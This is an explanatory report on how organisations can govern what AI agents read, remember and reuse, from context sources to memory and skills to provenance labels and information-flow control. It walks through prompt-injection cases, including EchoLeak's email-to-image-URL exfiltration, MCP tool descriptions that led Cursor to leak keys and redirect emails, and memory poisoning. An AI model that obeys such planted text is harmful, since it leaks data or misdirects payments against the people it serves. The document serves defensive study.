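# Governing what AI agents read, remember and reuse: context sources, memory and skills

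## What an agent works from, and why it needs control

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calling tools such as search, email or a payment system. At each step, the model's behavior depends on its training and on the text the surrounding software gives it, including instructions, the user's request, documents, the results of earlier tool calls, notes from past sessions and packaged procedures. The agent's working state consists of this text and the stored notes, procedures and task records that the agent can load when needed.

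Governing the working state means deciding what may enter it, recording where each piece came from, keeping each customer's material separate, and removing material that proves wrong or that someone has a right to have removed. This matters because an organisation approves an agent under a control profile (its permissions, approvals, monitoring and separation from other systems), and a change in working state can make that profile inadequate even if the model, code and permissions stay the same. For example, a firm that let an agent read its own price list may want different safeguards once the agent reads incoming mail.

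### One step of an agent

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and stores its memory. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide it into eight components, which include context and memory, standing instructions and procedures, the permission model, and the technical barriers around whatever the agent runs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as existing to give the model at every step everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. That is an ideal, but it identifies the harness's task, which is to select what the model sees. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one harness and 12% with another, though the comparison did not hold computing effort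 equal.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to handle supplier invoices, and an employee asks it to pay the Marsh Timber invoice if it matches the order. Before the model runs, the harness collects the wholesaler's standing instructions (payments above £5,000 need a manager's approval), the employee's request, the purchase order from a document index, and a note from a session in March that Marsh Timber bills in two instalments. It also lists the agent's skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task seems to call for them. At first the harness shows the model only each skill's name and short description, as *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) explains, and it loads the full file once the agent decides to use that skill. The model picks a skill for matching invoices to orders, then calls the mailbox tool to fetch the invoice.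 The document index and the mailbox are context sources, meaning places from which text or data reaches the model. Web pages, instruction files and connectors to other software are too.

Principals are the people, organisations, services or agents whose authority the system recognises, in this case the employee and the wholesaler. The supplier is not a principal, although its email is now in the same prompt as their instructions. If the wholesaler rents the agent from a software company that also serves other firms, each firm is a tenant, meaning a customer or organisational unit whose data the shared system must keep separate from other tenants' data.

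*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent assembles its prompt. The prompt is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from most weight to least, are system, developer, user and assistant. The role does not identify who wrote the text. Codex gathers "user instructions" from several places and sends them under the user role. InfoQ's (2026) summary of Bolin's article lists among the inputs AGENTS.md, the instruction files that software projects contain. A file on disk can therefore have the same role as a message an employee has just typed. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) puts saved memory and skills in the system prompt, so a note from last month can have the role with the most weight.

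The server then turns the whole list into one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything again. This repeats until the model returns an answer for the user. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a sentence added at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth.

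What an agent reads stays in its context until space runs short. Every model has a context window, a limit on the tokens it can handle in one call. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory, skills, tool descriptions and the model's own reasoning all compete for this space. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex shortens it through compaction, which replaces the long history with a smaller list of items that lets the agent continue. According to Bolin, one item in that list is now encrypted, so a customer who inspects the prompt afterwards cannot read everything the agent carried forward.

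In the wholesaler's case, the model finds that the invoice matches, calls the payment tool to draft a payment, and reports back. Before the session closes, the harness stores a new note, taken from the supplier's email, that Marsh Timber has changed its bank account.

### Data and instructions in one stream

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also applies the term to attempts that fail. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the system to approve the CV.

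SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, looks like a similar problem. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database cannot interpret the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, or mark which parts are data, but in his view the underlying technology still does not distinguish between them. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can induce it to misuse.

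Modern chat formats do mark where each message begins and who sent it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these markers are special tokens that no user or tool can insert, so a model could in principle identify the source of any passage by looking back to the nearest marker. But the models tested also rely on style, meaning and layout. When a tool result contained text made to resemble a user's message, six leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, carried out the request between 63% and 104% as often as when the user really sent it. The test let any text into the tool result unfiltered, which gave an attacker more freedom than some real tools would. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) had already traced this tendency to the models' internal representations, which are much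 the same for text that sounds like a user's and text that carries the user label.

This matters even when nobody is attacking. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with instructions that no single reply could satisfy, spread across an operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23 and 63%. If an operator's policy came first, every Qwen model tested followed the later instruction in most conflicts, while the gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. By the study's keyword count, at most 2.92% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict, so an operator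 who sees only replies will seldom learn that two instructions clashed. The study did not include commercial models, which may do better, but its results suggest that the order in which a harness happens to arrange its material can determine whose instruction the agent follows.

Developers have reduced the success rate of deliberate attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, showing that within fifteen attempts an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol failed about 0.05% of the time against attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of the time against attacks hidden in content that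 an agent processes. The two OpenAI tests differ, so the ratio between their results is only a rough guide, but Sol did worse on the kind of material that context sources supply.

Few people in the field expect the rate to reach zero. According to Schneier on Security, prevention is impossible in general but improving in specific cases. OpenAI wrote in a post, reported by Fortune (2025), that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A failure rate of 2% is a real achievement, but it differs in kind from the protection of a parameterised query, which does not fail on the fifteenth attempt. The same limit applies to an organisation's own rules. The wholesaler's line about payments above £5,000 is text that the model reads. Because guidance of this kind does not enforce anything, as Gertler and colleagues point out, enforcement has to come from something outside the model's discretion.

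### Material used once, remembered or copied

The harm a bad passage can do depends a good deal on how long the agent keeps it. An agent uses most of what it reads only once. The Marsh Timber invoice leaves the working state when the session ends, so if it contained something false, the damage is limited to what the agent did in that session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, observes that much ordinary safety reasoning depends on this reset. If the agent starts afresh each time, a designer only needs to check that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised.

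Persistent memory, information an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones, removes that assurance. The note about the bank account may come up the next time anyone pays Marsh Timber, in front of an employee who never saw the email behind it. Filtering that employee's request will not help, because the note is already in memory. Memory poisoning, the planting of false facts or instructions in memory so that they affect later sessions, is therefore a problem of its own. Users also write less of this material than they might think. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without telling the user.

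A skill is a set of files, so one team can write it, a website can distribute it, and agents in other firms can run it. A mistake in the wholesaler's memory misleads only the wholesaler, but in a popular invoice-matching skill it would mislead every firm that installed it, and a correction would reach only the firms that update. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, calls memory "executable influence". It likens context in general to a software supply chain, with producers, versions, dependencies and consumers, a comparison that seems to fit skills best.

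Short-lived material can also become long-lived. A line in an email can become a note, and an agent that saves its successful procedures may turn several notes into a skill. Each rewrite can lose details, such as an exact invoice number or the fact that a claim came from an outsider.

### What is at stake, and six questions to ask

Controls on working state protect integrity, confidentiality, availability and accountability. Integrity fails when the state is wrong, whether because it is outdated, mistaken or deliberately altered. Confidentiality fails when one user's or tenant's material reaches another. Availability fails when the agent cannot access information it needs, perhaps because a summary dropped it or plausible but irrelevant notes crowded it out of the context window. Accountability is the hardest of the four to protect once state persists. Ding and colleagues describe it as the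 ability to record what information the system had, when it had it and why it acted, and to find and repair state that later proves contaminated. Good retrieval does not provide accountability, because an agent can retrieve a fact perfectly even when nobody can establish whether it may still be used to decide a payment.

They propose six questions for any stored item. Applied to the wholesaler's agent, the questions look like this:

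| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits this item to influence an action? | A manager's waiver of sign-off for Marsh Timber ended in June and cannot license a payment in October. |
| Scope | Which user, task, tool, period or group may use it? | One employee's preferred payment date does not apply to a colleague's invoices. |
| Mutability | Can it change, expire or give way to a newer item? | A confirmed new account number replaces the old one. |
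| Provenance | Which source, time and transformations produced it? | The bank-account note is a model's summary of an email from the supplier. |
| Recoverability | Can the organisation reverse the item and the decisions it caused? | If the note is false, staff can find every payment that relied on it. |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or an executable commitment? | "Bills in two instalments" is evidence; a scheduled monthly transfer is a commitment. |

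The properties depend on one another. Provenance often supplies the evidence for authority, and it is needed to trace the consequences of a bad record. The more actionable a record is, the stricter the requirements on its other properties should be, since a mistaken observation may do little harm while a mistaken commitment sends money. Ding and colleagues complain that current systems rarely label their state with these properties, so they store and retrieve an advisory note in the same way as a procedure with real effects, and give both the same trust.

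A review of 435 works, mostly from 2023 to mid-2026, coded each one by the operations and properties it addresses. Retrieving stored state appears in 269 works, writing it in 200, auditing in 88, and forgetting in 66. Rollback, the reversal of a change and its effects, appears in only 27. Of the six properties, mutability appears most often, in 160 works, and authority least often, in 72. None of the works reports how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it took.

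These figures are meant to map a limited scope of research, not to count all of it. Agreement between the two coders was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58 for operations and 0.44 for properties), and of the 19 sampled works that either coder marked for rollback, both marked only 11. The figure of 27 also combines three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, which is rarer than the total suggests. But the search deliberately targeted work on governance, which should have raised its share, and a gap of 269 to 27 would remain after a lot of recoding. The imbalance is also shrinking. The proportion of each year's works that touch auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% to 46% over the period. All of these figures cover published research, and companies may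 have built controls that they have not written up.

Ding and colleagues also consider the objection that this neglect is a sensible choice of priorities. Much of what agents store is disposable, and many agents serve one trusted user, so elaborate governance would add overhead and remove little risk. They accept this where stored state is short-lived. They reply that production systems already hold credentials, permissions and records of open tasks, and that corruption in these carries over from session to session. They add that documented failures occur even in small and trusted settings, and that some agents built to learn from stored experience performed worse over long runs than agents with no memory. The reply seems right, but it leaves each organisation to work out which of its stored items are consequential. The note about Marsh Timber's bank account is consequential and a preference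 for short replies probably isn't, but the harness stored the note with nothing to mark the difference.

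## Choosing and restricting context sources

The note about Marsh Timber's bank account began as an email, which the agent could read because someone had connected the agent to the mailbox. Choosing which sources to connect is an organisation's first chance to control working state. Organisations usually do this with an allowlist, which names the sources an agent may read, and a harness that blocks all others.

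### From inventory to expiry

The organisation first lists everything that already reaches the model. The wholesaler would include its index of purchase orders, the mailbox, the connector to the payment system and the file of standing instructions. It could easily miss the descriptions that come with a connector's tools, which the model reads even when nobody uses the tools. Each source then needs a named owner who is responsible for it and is told about changes. In guidance on agents that act as well as read, Microsoft (2026) asks for a documented owner for any third-party server before production use.

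The owner records why the agent needs the source. An agent that matches invoices to orders needs to read the accounts mailbox, but not the finance director's. The owner also records who can write to the source, which may be many more people than can read it. Anyone can send a message to the accounts mailbox, for example, while only the purchasing team can add a purchase order. A model may follow instructions wherever it finds them, so anyone who can write to a source can try to direct the agent.

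Sensitivity concerns the harm that would follow if a source's contents leaked. A public web page has nothing to leak, but a stranger may have written it. Payroll records, which few people can write to, would do a lot of damage if leaked. An agent that reads both could follow an instruction on the page and send the payroll out, so whoever approves a source has to consider it alongside the agent's other sources and tools. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, argue that risk is a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine several servers in one session. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. Someone reviewing only the calendar server would have had little reason to refuse it.

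If the source is a file, the approver can pin it with a content hash, a short value that changes if the file changes. The harness stores the hash with the approval, recomputes it before each use, and does not load the file if the values differ. A match shows that the agent is reading the approved file, but it is not evidence that the approver understood the file or that its contents are true. Pinning does not work for a mailbox, which has to receive new messages to be useful.

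Approval lets an agent use a source, but each time the agent reads an item, the system must still check whether the employee using the agent may see it. Finally, approvals should expire unless the owner renews them, and the material in the source needs dates too. Futurium's *From Agentic Harness to Evidence Harness*, a community post on a European Commission website, gives the hypothetical case of a compliance team that lowers its threshold for human review from €50,000 to €20,000. The agent keeps using €50,000 because the old figure remains in its history or in a summary. People are unlikely to recognise this as a hallucination because the rule was once real.

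How much these steps achieve depends on the kind of source:

| Kind of source | Who can usually write to it | What a hash can pin | What approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal document index | Employees, and outsiders whose files employees upload | Reference documents that seldom change | Which items a given employee may see today |
| Email and open web pages | Almost anyone | Saved copies of pages | Everything that arrives later |
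| MCP server | Its operator, and whoever supplies the data it returns | Tool names, descriptions and parameters | The server's code and its results |
| Repository instruction file | Anyone who can change the repository | The whole file | Whether the reviewer foresaw its effect on the agent |

### Internal document indexes

An internal index is a searchable copy of an organisation's documents. The harness sends it a query, the index returns the passages that match best, and the harness adds them to the model's context. Most employees aren't allowed to see everything in the index, so each search has to be restricted. Telling the model not to reveal payroll data is a poor safeguard, because by then the data is already in its context.

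Daly's *Context Engineering for Commercial Agent Systems* describes how to make the check. The harness attaches an identity record to every query, listing the tenant, the user, the user's roles and the policy version in force. In Daly's sample code, the search stops if the tenant or policy version is missing. The index then removes expired material and anything the user may not see, and ranks the rest by relevance. Daly insists on this order because forbidden material can otherwise still influence the results. Filtering last can also leave too few results. If a search first picks the ten best passages and eight are off limits, the user gets only two. Daly presents his advice as a field guide from building commercial systems, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but the case for filtering first also rests on the reasons above.

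An index may also keep its own copy of each document's permissions. If an employee changes department on Monday and the index doesn't refresh until Friday, the agent can read the old department's files on that employee's behalf for four days. Checking permissions in the original system at the moment of reading closes this gap but slows the search.

An organisation may want to keep an agent away from material that the employee is free to read, so permissions alone are not enough. Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats, can restrict it further in at least two ways. They can hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot, or use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop it from processing emails and documents with a given sensitivity label, such as "Confidential".

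In early 2026 the label exclusion failed. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Messages in other folders appeared unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

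Microsoft's defence was that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, according to a statement in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. This seems right about access, since the messages were the user's own. The NHS in England, whose support site carried the notice, likewise told the BBC that the contents stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed, according to TahawulTech. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept. Perhaps the administrators' settings were intact, but the software was not applying them to certain folders. A permission check would not have caught this, because the user had permission to see the messages.

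Organisations can test for such faults themselves. After the fix, the article's author sent a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot withheld the contents but revealed that a sensitive message on the subject existed. An administrator could put a similar decoy in every folder and document store, and repeat the question after each product update. Sent Items is an obvious folder to include, and the author wonders why Microsoft's own testing missed it.

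### Email and open web pages

An organisation that approves a mailbox as a source also approves whatever strangers later send to it. The EchoLeak flaw in Copilot shows the risk from even a single message. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which Ravia's team at Aim Labs, a security research group, built and reported to Microsoft.

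The attacker sends an employee one long email. The attacker words its instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentions AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. The email repeats them under headings such as HR questions and leave of absence, so that Copilot's search is likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asks about everyday matters. A model that follows the instructions looks for the most sensitive information in its context and puts it into the web address of an image.

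Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed one of the less common ways of writing them. The employee's browser would then try to load the image without a click. The attacker's server was not on the list of sites from which the browser could load images. However, a Microsoft Teams address on the list would fetch any page on request, so it passed the stolen data to the attacker.

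A check of the employee's permissions would have passed at every point, because the email was in the employee's own mailbox and the employee was entitled to the data. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside the organisation gets the model to use trusted data from inside it. To catch this, the system must compare the origins of the two, which requires labels that stay attached to content (covered in the next section).

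Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also records no exploitation in the wild. It's less clear whether administrators could have prevented an attack. Ravia writes that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have helped. But in Aim Labs' *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability*, the same team blames Copilot's default configuration and says organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting was available and worked as described, it would have kept the malicious email out of the context. Customers who kept the default would then have chosen to let Copilot read external emails, probably without realising it.

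Truesec, a security firm, suggests that organisations consider blocking Copilot and similar tools from corporate mail. This may be a reasonable trade-off where an assistant is mainly used to summarise documents. The wholesaler's agent can't do its work without incoming invoices, but it could read a mailbox used only for invoices, accept messages only from suppliers on file, and open a message only when an employee asks about that invoice. These limits would keep out strangers but not a thief who has taken over a real supplier's account, which is one possible explanation for the email about Marsh Timber's new bank details.

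Even a low failure rate matters when strangers can keep emailing an agent at almost no cost. If hidden attacks succeeded independently at the 3.77% rate from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker who sent fifty emails would have about an 85% chance of at least one success. The true figure could be much lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists an email once may well resist all its near copies.

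An administrator can restrict the agent to certain web domains. However, an approved site may still carry comments, reviews or advertisements from outsiders, and its owner can change any page after the approval. For reference material that changes slowly, such as a table of tax rates, the organisation can save a copy, review it, pin it by hash and direct the agent to it. The copy needs an expiry date, or the agent will apply last year's rates. This method doesn't work for live search, because the agent needs pages that nobody in the organisation has read. Text hidden on those pages can also end up in the agent's memory, which a later section discusses.

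### Connectors and their tool descriptions

MCP lets a harness connect to servers, which are programs that offer tools for tasks such as looking up a supplier or sending an email. Under the July specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client, which is the part of the harness that communicates with a server, requests the server's list of tools and receives each tool's name and a description in ordinary language. The harness gives these descriptions to the model so that it can choose a tool. Text written by the server's developer therefore enters the model's context before any of the server's tools is used.

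Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the danger with a tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to first read a configuration file and a private login key, then pass their contents along in an extra parameter called "sidenote". Cursor, a coding agent, followed them. It asked the user for confirmation, but the dialog did not show the full contents of the call. In a second experiment, the adding tool's description included a false claim that all emails had to go to a particular address to avoid technical problems. Cursor then used another server's trusted email tool to send the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The adding tool did not have to run for this to happen. Both demonstrations were on one product in April 2025, and no success rates were given. Current models may refuse such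 crude instructions more often, but tool descriptions still enter the context in the same way.

The November specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) tells developers to treat descriptions of what a tool does as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also says the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so whoever builds or runs the harness has to enforce them.

A server can also change what it sends after someone has decided to trust it. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) diagram of the message flow, a server can announce that its tools have changed, and the client then requests the list again and receives the new descriptions. The diagram shows no step where a person approves the new text. Invariant Labs calls a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull".

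Microsoft's guidance describes a case close to the wholesaler's. A finance team connects its invoice agent to an outside server that checks suppliers' banking details. The service owner approves the server without a separate security review. Later, a developer changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. The new description directs the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to each call, supposedly as a fraud check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary with the request, and the server returns a plausible answer. The agent has used only approved tools and the analyst's own permissions.

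A changed tool description therefore needs a new approval, since the reviewer approved the server based on text that the agent no longer uses. Microsoft advises organisations to treat a tool description like a system prompt and to review changes to it with the same rigour.

The frequency of such attacks is uncertain. Microsoft reports that these techniques were used in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but it identifies no affected organisation. As of April, PolicyLayer (2026), a vendor in this field, had found no publicly named victim of a change made after approval. It treats the known case of postmark-mcp as different because that package was already compromised when users first installed it. Still, the attack works in demonstrations and the basic defence takes little effort, so there is a good case for adopting it before any victim is named.

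The client computes a hash of each tool's name, description and parameters at approval, and compares it every time it fetches the tool list. If anything has changed, it withholds the tool until a reviewer has seen the difference. The software described on Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* page does roughly this. It accepts the first configuration it encounters and requires manual approval for updates, so it would not by itself detect a server that was malicious from the start. The July revision of MCP should make comparison easier. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes says that a server's tool list no longer varies between connections, and the specification also calls for a consistent order. A server that follows these rules should therefore send the same text to a reviewer and a running agent, but a malicious one can ignore them, so the client has to check each time.

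A hash of the description does not cover the server's code or the data it returns. An organisation that runs the server itself can fix the software version, but if an outside company runs it, the code can change while the description stays the same. Pinning descriptions also creates review work, because developers correct typing errors and reword descriptions for good reasons, and a reviewer who has seen many harmless changes may approve the next one without reading it. An organisation can reduce this work by connecting fewer servers and tools. Microsoft recommends an organisation-wide allowlist of MCP publishers and servers, with the "Allow all" setting off and only the tools each agent needs switched on.

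### Instruction files in repositories

A repository is the shared folder where programmers keep a project's code and a full history of its changes. Many repositories now contain an instruction file for coding agents, usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which might explain how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Because the agent loads the file as instructions, any person who can change the repository, or any agent with permission to edit files, can instruct every colleague's agent.

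Code review provides some control over changes to AGENTS.md. In a team that requires review, a second person can see each changed line and must approve the change before it is merged. The history then shows who wrote each line and who approved it, which is usually a better record than a mailbox or remote server provides.

But an agent can also read instructions that nobody else has reviewed. Daly lists several layers of instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including an organisation's managed policy, project files, a user's own files, local project files and notes that the agent saves automatically. A project's reviewers don't normally see a colleague's personal file or the automatic notes. In Windsurf, another coding tool, the scope of an AGENTS.md file depends on its folder, so a file deep in the project can direct work on one component without the main team noticing.

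An agent may also load a project's instructions before anyone has read them, as when a programmer downloads an outside project and starts an agent in it. A similar problem can arise when a team uses an agent to review proposed changes. If the agent takes its instruction file from the proposal, the person who submitted the changes can tell it what to overlook. Loading the file from the accepted main version avoids this.

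Reviewers may also see the file but misjudge it. A line such as "run the setup script before testing" looks like ordinary documentation to a person, but an agent may run the script on every task with the programmer's credentials. A team can require a designated reviewer for files with these names in any folder, and prevent agents from changing them without approval. These files are short and rarely change, so they are well suited to pinning by hash. If an instruction file refers the agent to other files, the harness needs to pin those too, because an attacker could change the setup script without changing AGENTS.md.

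### Whether an allowlist protects anything

The main objection to allowlists is that approving a channel does not vet what outsiders put into it, and the failures above support this objection. In EchoLeak, the employee's mailbox was a source Copilot was supposed to read, and in Microsoft's scenario, the outside server was on the allowlist. The browser's list of image sites in EchoLeak failed for the same reason, since the Teams address was legitimate but would fetch a page for anybody.

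An allowlist limits who can write to an agent for some sources but not others. When the wholesaler restricts its agent to the purchase-order index, only a purchasing team whose members it can name can put text in front of the model, so an attacker must first deceive or impersonate one of them. Adding Outlook to the same allowlist removes this limit, because anyone can send an email. Allowlisting an MCP server limits who writes the tool descriptions, but a calendar server will still return invitations from strangers.

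A list of allowed sources helps only when its entries are specific enough to exclude somebody, such as "Invoices from suppliers on file" rather than "Outlook". But if the list is so tight that the agent cannot open a document an employee needs, the employee may paste the text into the chat. The text then arrives as a message from the user, and the model may give it more weight than it would have given the original. An administrator who blocks a source should probably offer a way to request it.

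Even a specific entry would have let the Marsh Timber email through if it came from the supplier's usual address. Someone at the wholesaler would still have to phone Marsh Timber, using a number from the wholesaler's own records, before the agent paid into the new account.

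## Tracking where information came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. It can show staff at the wholesaler that the bank-account note in the agent's memory came from an email, which they need to know before they would think to phone Marsh Timber. A harness can also check this record before the agent acts, and refuse to change a supplier's bank details when the new number comes only from an email.

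### Records and signatures

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, propose a signed record for every item in an agent's memory. For the Marsh Timber note, it would look roughly like this:

| Field | Content for the note |
|---|---|
| Writer | The wholesaler's agent |
| Source | A hash of the supplier's email |
| Context | A hash of the prompt from which the agent wrote the note |
| Parents | The stored items that fed into the note, each with a weight for its influence |
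| Trust level | Untrusted, because the note derives from an outside email |
| Time | When the agent saved the note |
| Signature | A code computed from all the other fields with the agent's private key |

An organisation may want another field for the transformation, such as "summarised by a model".

An item's trust level has to come from the channel through which it arrived, since whoever wrote the text could have put any claim in it. In Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi (2026) tests in *Utility Under Attack*, a user's messages count as internal, while web pages, tool results and other agents' notes count as untrusted. Software that saves an item can lower the item's level but cannot raise it above the software's own level. The level doesn't indicate whether a particular item is true, since a stranger's email may be accurate and a colleague's purchase order may contain a typing error.

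The harness uses the signature and the writer's public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. If someone edits the note or its trust level, the check fails and MemLineage drops the item before it reaches the model. MemLineage also enters each record in a log that permits only additions, so a deletion leaves a visible marker.

None of this shows that the note is true or safe to follow. The agent did write that Marsh Timber had changed its bank account, so the signature is valid even if a thief sent the email. Ouyang and Hou tested signatures alone against three scripted attacks. The signatures stopped the attack in which an outsider without a registered key planted the entry, but failed in the two where the bad entry carried the agent's own signature. In a test described in *MutMem* (2026), 500 planted passages kept their valid signed records after the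 system had classed every one as probable poison.

The source field is still useful for recovery. In *memorywire* (2026), deleting everything from untrusted sources was the most effective of seven recovery procedures, although it could not remove a bad instruction inside an otherwise legitimate item from a trusted source.

### How labels combine

An agent rarely acts on a single document, so the harness needs a rule for material with several sources. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, provides one. Each item has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. Anything derived from several items takes the lowest integrity among them and the highest confidentiality. In the notation of Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*,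 if z derives from x and y, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔, the "join", gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. With lists of readers, the join is the set of people who appear on both lists.

Suppose an employee asks the wholesaler's agent to summarise the approved payment policy together with an email in which Marsh Timber asks to be paid into a new account.

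| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment policy | Trusted | Accounts team, finance director |
| Marsh Timber's email | Untrusted | Accounts team, Marsh Timber |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Accounts team |

The whole summary is untrusted, even where it repeats the policy word for word, because the harness can't determine which of the model's sentences the email influenced.

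The agent then proposes to change Marsh Timber's bank account. Before any tool runs, the harness checks the label of the context that led to the call and the label of each argument. It permits the call only if none of these labels is more restrictive than the tool allows. Kolluri and colleagues describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. A "trusted action" requires the agent to have decided on the call in a trusted context, with trusted values for any arguments that matter. A "permitted flow" requires every recipient of some data to be on that data's list of readers.

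Changing a bank account should be a trusted action. The agent's context includes the untrusted summary, and the new account number comes from the email, so the harness blocks the change or refers it to a person. It does this whether or not the email is genuine and whether or not the model believed it. If the employee phones Marsh Timber and then types the confirmed number into a fresh request, both the decision and the number come from a trusted source, and the change can go through.

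The agent might also offer to send the summary to Marsh Timber. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues allow a call that satisfies either policy, but this one satisfies neither. The context is untrusted, and Marsh Timber is not allowed to read the payment policy, which would tell it that payments below £5,000 need no manager's approval. The same test would have blocked EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot described earlier, if the system treated loading an image from an outside address as sending data.

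### CaMeL and FIDES

The rule soon becomes unworkable for an ordinary agent, because once the agent has read one email, its whole context is untrusted and every consequential action needs approval. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, avoid much of this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. They build on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which a second, quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

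*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how CaMeL works. If an employee asks the agent to pay the Marsh Timber invoice if it matches the order, the planning model receives only that request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the invoice and the order, extracts the figures, compares them and drafts a payment. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a figure from the invoice, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores it as a variable tagged with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

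A hidden instruction in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before the system opened the invoice. The instruction could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong account number, which the program would then pass to the right tool. The tags are meant to prevent this attack, which the dual LLM pattern allows.

CaMeL gives up some flexibility in exchange. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, so it could not carry out a request such as "do whatever is on today's to-do list". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as a program's ability to inspect and alter itself make it hard to prove before a plan runs that information will flow only where it should. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on checks made while the plan is running.

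*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives the planner more choice. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can then ask the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. It can also read the variable in full, but its context then becomes untrusted and the harness restricts what it can do next.

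Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with attacks planted in the data. With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With the policy checks off, attacks got through in every design they tried, including FIDES, so hiding text was not enough alone. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without policy enforcement, the added machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

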